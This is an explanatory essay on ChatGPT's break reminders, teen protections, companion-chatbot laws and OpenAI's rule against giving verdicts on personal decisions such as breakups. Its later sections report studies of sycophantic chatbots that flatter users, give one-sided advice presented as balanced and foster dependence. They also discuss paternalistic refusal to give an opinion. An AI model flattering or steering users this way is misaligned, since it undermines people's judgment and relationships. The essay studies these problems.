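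By the third week, people in the Wellspent group had cut their daily time on their most troublesome app, usually Instagram, by about 29 minutes relative to the control group. After about a third of the reminders, people stopped using the app within a minute. So reminders can change behavior, at least for a few weeks, even without blocking the app.

There are three reasons to be careful with the 29-minute figure. The screen-time data cover only 45 of the 70 participants. The Wellspent group started at 77 minutes a day, compared with 59 for the control group, so it had more room to fall. One author works for the company that makes the app.

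The benefits beyond saved time are also uncertain. Participants who had the app felt their smartphone use had become less of a problem, but their scores on the trial's main measure, a questionnaire about addictive social media use, did not improve significantly. An earlier paper from the same project found no overall effect on well-being or stress, although stress fell among people whose smartphone use had been most problematic at the start.

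Wellspent also differs from ChatGPT's reminder in that its users set their own limits. They chose which app to restrict, how many minutes to allow themselves, how often the message should return, and what they would rather be doing. OpenAI promised its reminder under the heading "Keeping you in control of your time", but the company chose the timing and announced no setting for users to change it. YouTube viewers can choose how often their reminder appears or turn it off, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*.

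The other difference is how often people saw the messages. Mertens and colleagues recorded 19,522 reminders in the second week, an average of about 80 a day for each of 35 people, though some participants complained of a bug that made reminders return after they had dismissed them. A pop-up that appears only in long sessions must be far rarer, so it would be a mistake to expect a 29-minute effect from it.

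The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority tested a stronger interruption in *Disrupting Social Media Habits*, an experiment that followed 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for six weeks. They had been spending an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. The Authority added small interruptions to every session, such as a six-second wait with a calming animation before an app opened. Daily activity fell by 31% to 36%, with the largest drops among the heaviest users and those with low self-control.

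The wait was only six seconds, yet the teenagers gave up on 13% to 28% of their attempts to open an app when interrupted. They were just as satisfied with social media as before. The wait probably works because it comes before the person has started, when there is still little to give up. ChatGPT's reminder, by contrast, arrives when the user is deep in a conversation and may be waiting for an answer.

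A wait before each session would also reach a student who has twenty short chats in a day and would never trigger a session timer. But it could harm someone in a crisis by discouraging them from asking for help, and it would annoy the many people who open ChatGPT for a quick fact. OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by adding the wait only after, say, the tenth visit of the day, or by letting users turn it on.

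Neither experiment involved chatbots. Nobody needs to finish a social media feed, but a ChatGPT user is often in the middle of a task. The chatbot also replies to the user personally, and its replies can counteract the pop-up. If reminders had come every 90 minutes, Allan Brooks, who chatted for some 14 hours a day, would have seen about nine daily while the chatbot encouraged him to continue.

### A test of nudges in chatbots

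The closest experiment with chatbots tested warnings about their replies rather than reminders to take a break. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 people who used ChatGPT or Claude for at least an hour a day and had them install a browser extension. The extension used a second AI model, by default from a different company, to check each reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and made-up facts. It hid its warnings for the first week and showed them during the second.

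Almost everyone liked it, and 44 of the 45 participants said it had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behavior changed much less. As one participant wrote, "My style didn't change ... but my awareness did." Participants questioned the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 8.7% of the flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference small enough to be chance.

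Participants also reported seeking other viewpoints less often in the week with warnings. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that some people treated the extension as a safety net and so felt less need to check things themselves. The study had no control group, so the drop may only reflect different tasks in the two weeks. But OpenAI's break reminders could have a similar effect, since a user who hasn't seen one might conclude that their use is healthy.

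The study doesn't show whether a break reminder makes people stop, because stopping is simpler than checking a doubtful claim. It does show that OpenAI shouldn't judge the feature by asking users whether they find it helpful, since people can approve of a warning and carry on as before.

### Reminders for teenagers

OpenAI's clearest changes to the feature came in the summer of 2026 and applied to teenagers. In July, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced "more frequent break reminders" for teens who spend a long time in ChatGPT. A month later, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, and turns it on automatically for users it believes to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions the reminders but gives no threshold for when they appear.

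Teenagers get a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, according to a CNN report that ABC7 San Francisco ran as *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). This is a better rule than timing one unbroken session, because several shorter chats can add up. A teenager who had eighteen five-minute chats within three hours would get the reminder, but one who spread twenty over a whole day would not.

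In October, OpenAI said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three straight hours (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but the main worry was always the small group of very heavy users, which a low average can hide. Two percent of a million teenagers would be 20,000. The figures also don't show how many teenagers the 90-minute rule reaches or what they do when the reminder appears.

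Parents have a much stronger tool. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that "Quiet hours" make ChatGPT unavailable to a teenager at set times, so there is no message to dismiss. But the feature is off by default and works only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If so, most teenagers have only the pop-up, and those with the least attentive parents are the least likely to have anything more.

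### Legal requirements

Some US states now require companion chatbots to show regular reminders. In California, SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break and remind the user that it is not human at least every three hours of continuing interaction. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires companies to notify users at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, but it doesn't mention breaks.

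Whether these laws apply to ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition probably covers ChatGPT, since many people use it for more than work. New York's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted emotional questions. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it did not design ChatGPT for that.

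OpenAI's 90-minute rule for teenagers is stricter than California's three-hour rule. Neither law would have required ChatGPT to suggest breaks to Brooks or to the other adults whose cases led to the August announcement. Both laws also count continuous use, so they do little about frequent short visits.

California's notice combines a suggestion to take a break with a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. These messages can have very different effects. The suggestion concerns the user's time, while the reminder concerns the user's relationship with the chatbot, and someone with few other relationships may find it painful. OpenAI has started to use both messages with teenagers. Its help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes reminders that may encourage breaks and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool.

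The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that "not human" reminders may harm isolated users. They argue that most people who confide in a chatbot already know it isn't human, and that some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip. If someone feels that only the chatbot supports them, the reminder may make them more aware of how alone they are.

Their warning is based on earlier research on chatbot users, not on a trial of the reminders. It also applies to some users more than others, since a person who has come to believe that ChatGPT is conscious may need to hear that it isn't. But the Carnegie Mellon study offers their argument a little support. Participants found only 42% of the warnings about human-like behavior helpful, compared with 80% of those about overconfidence. OpenAI's original break reminder avoids this risk because it doesn't mention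 what the user is talking to.

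## Helping with personal decisions without making them

OpenAI's third promise in August 2025 was that ChatGPT would stop answering questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" Instead, it should ask questions and weigh pros and cons, an approach OpenAI called "guiding—not deciding".

OpenAI said only that the new behavior for "high-stakes personal decisions" was "rolling out soon", and did not define "high-stakes" beyond its one example. Because it released GPT-5 three days later, a user who got a different kind of answer about her boyfriend that month couldn't have known whether the promised change or the new model was responsible. The mental health scores OpenAI published in October 2025 don't help answer this either, since people can ask whether to leave a partner without showing any of the signs those tests cover.

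### Reasons to withhold an answer

ChatGPT gets only one side of the story. A woman who writes to it an hour after a fight with her boyfriend will describe him as he looks to her that evening, and he isn't there to add that she had been reading his messages. A friend would probably have met him, but ChatGPT has only her account, from what she types and whatever it has stored from her earlier chats.

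People may also follow a chatbot's advice too readily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) studied 50 professional analysts doing a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. Researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts can't have agreed so often just because the agent was right. These were work decisions, and most people would probably defend their view of their own relationship more firmly. But the analysts were professionals, and someone asking about a breakup may be upset and short of sleep.

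Two weeks before the announcement, Sam Altman had given another reason. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described young people who say "I can't make any decision in my life without telling ChatGPT everything" and then do whatever it says. He called this really common and said OpenAI was studying it. Even if ChatGPT gave far better advice than any human therapist, he said, collectively deciding to live the way an AI tells us "feels bad and dangerous". In May, Fortune (2025) had quoted him saying, without expressing worry, that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do".

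If Altman is right that the problem is people handing over their decisions, better models could make it worse even as they fixed bad advice, because good advice would give people more reason to hand them over.

The habit seems to be growing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 68,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated the models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions, with younger users doing so more. They also studied 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who often hadn't realized they were using chatbots this way and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. The sample is small, but their reaction suggests that people who ask for a verdict don't always want one on reflection. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026),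 based on 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, also concluded that the potential for AI to undermine users' judgment appears to be increasing.

OpenAI's rule would address only part of this. A student can still take every decision to ChatGPT when it replies with questions, and the questions may keep her in the conversation longer.

### What a good answer involves

ChatGPT first has to recognize a high-stakes personal decision. OpenAI's example is easy to recognize because it begins with "Should I". Someone who types "Write a text telling my boyfriend it's over" may be just as undecided, but a system that looks only for questions would write the text. Other "Should I" questions, such as whether to get bangs, are low-stakes and don't call for a discussion of the user's values.

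After that, ChatGPT has to ask for whatever is missing, set out the considerations on both sides, and leave the choice to the user. In an invented example, a user writes that her boyfriend of two years forgot her birthday and has been distant since he started a new job in March. She asks whether she should end it.

A bad reply would be: "You deserve someone who puts you first. Honestly, it sounds like you already know the answer." This gives her a verdict but presents it as her own conclusion.

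ChatGPT would do better to ask whether things were good before March and whether she has told him how she feels. If she answers that they were happy, and that she has said nothing because she wanted him to notice on his own, ChatGPT could write: "The distance might be about the job and pass. It might also be how he handles stress, which you would have to live with if you stayed. He may not know how much the birthday hurt. What would you need to hear from him to want to stay?" She still has to decide, but she now has a reason to talk to him first.

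ChatGPT could also follow OpenAI's rule exactly and still fail. It could list five reasons to leave, all in the user's own words, and only one reason to stay, that she might be lonely. It could ask "How does it feel when he ignores you?", which assumes that he does. A reply like this flatters her as much as telling her to leave would, and it may be more persuasive because it looks balanced.

### Experiments on flattering advice

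*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how such advice affects people in a personal conflict. In one experiment, participants considered a hypothetical chat, and in another they chatted live with a model. Both experiments compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one and measured how willing participants were to repair the conflict.

Willingness was 28% lower with the sycophantic model in the hypothetical chat and 10% lower in the live one. The live result deserves more weight because a live chat is closer to how people use chatbots. The confidence interval for that result is roughly 5% to 15%, so the effect is probably real but modest.

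The researchers also looked for an explanation in the replies. The non-sycophantic advice more often prompted people to consider the other person, which may be why those who received it were more willing to make up. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirming. If it holds up, getting the user to think about the boyfriend's side would be a more useful target for OpenAI than a ban on verdicts.

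The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologized. Repair also isn't always the right outcome, since some relationships should end. And the experiments compared flattering advice with unflattering advice, so they didn't test whether withholding a verdict helps. OpenAI could easily check whether its rule prevents flattery by writing up the same quarrel from each partner's point of view and giving both versions to ChatGPT. If each partner got a list that favored leaving the other, the rule would not be working.

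The effects may also build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI, and by the end they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The researchers argue that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their human relationships. That is a particular problem when the chatbot's advice is one-sided, because friends and family are the people most likely to challenge it.

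### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend shoved her against a wall last night and asks whether she should leave. ChatGPT should tell her plainly that this is violence and that it isn't her fault, ask whether she is safe now, and point her to a domestic violence hotline. It shouldn't give her a balanced list of pros and cons, which would treat the violence as one consideration among several. It still has a good reason not to tell her to leave that night, because leaving a violent partner can be dangerous and a trained advocate can help her plan it. Hearing only one side matters much less here, since an unneeded hotline number does almost no harm. OpenAI's August rule made no exception for such cases, although its promise to respond better to distress might cover some of them.

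A frank opinion is harder to rule out than OpenAI's wording suggests. A man might spend three months deciding whether to leave his girlfriend because he wants children and she doesn't. After talking to her, his brother and a counselor, he explains all this to ChatGPT and asks what it honestly thinks. More questions would be evasive, and a list of pros and cons would tell him nothing new. Refusing to answer would be paternalistic, since it would imply that he can't hear an opinion without obeying it.

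OpenAI takes this complaint seriously in general. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its rules for model behavior, makes as many instructions as possible into defaults that users can override, in order to "avoid being paternalistic." A good answer to this man would give an opinion and explain what it depends on: the disagreement about children is unlikely to go away, so the case for leaving looks stronger, unless one of them might really change their mind. He knows whether that is likely and can discount the opinion if it is. Giving an opinion breaks the August rule as written but respects its purpose, because he has already thought the decision through.

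OpenAI also has a self-interested reason to prefer the strict version, since people can't blame ChatGPT for a breakup it never recommended. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* observed that the August changes give the company "some cover from criticism".

9to5Mac also pointed out that a user who dislikes ChatGPT's answer can ask again. She might leave out the new job, or add that her sister thinks she should go. In the same conversation, ChatGPT can point out that she has changed the wording but not the facts. In a new chat with memory switched off, it has no access to her earlier question.

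9to5Mac treats this as an argument for OpenAI's rule, saying ChatGPT shouldn't give absolute answers if users can get whichever one they like. That seems right for verdicts, but the rule wouldn't stop the same user from asking for "reasons to leave him" and getting a page of them.

### The Model Spec since October 2026

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Two of the values bear directly on personal decisions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, and human agency as strengthening their ability to understand,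 choose and act for themselves.

These values conflict when someone demands a verdict, because faithfulness to her intent seems to favor giving her one, while agency seems to favor making her think. Under the OpenAI guidance quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may consider how the user would respond to something she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more slowly. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. But the model must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, which would mean "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

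This suggests that ChatGPT could ask the user who wants a breakup text whether she wants to sleep on it. If she says no, it should write the text. Mowshowitz summarizes his view more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots but let them be idiots.

The new Spec appears looser on opinions than the August rule. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America adds that the request must be explicit, and that the model shouldn't infer it from what it thinks the user wants to hear. ChatGPT could therefore give the man with the three-month dilemma a frank opinion. OpenAI's original example remains unsettled, because "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" is arguably an explicit request to take a side. OpenAI ruled out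 answering that question in August 2025, but under the new default ChatGPT could defensibly answer or decline.

OpenAI also added guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Memory could help with the user who keeps rephrasing, since ChatGPT could have a record that she asked the same thing yesterday. That record could just as easily reveal which answer she was hoping for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as it did in the 2025 version.

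Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fair example, since almost everyone would agree it can wait until morning. That example gives ChatGPT little help with a user who has already waited three months and wants its opinion.
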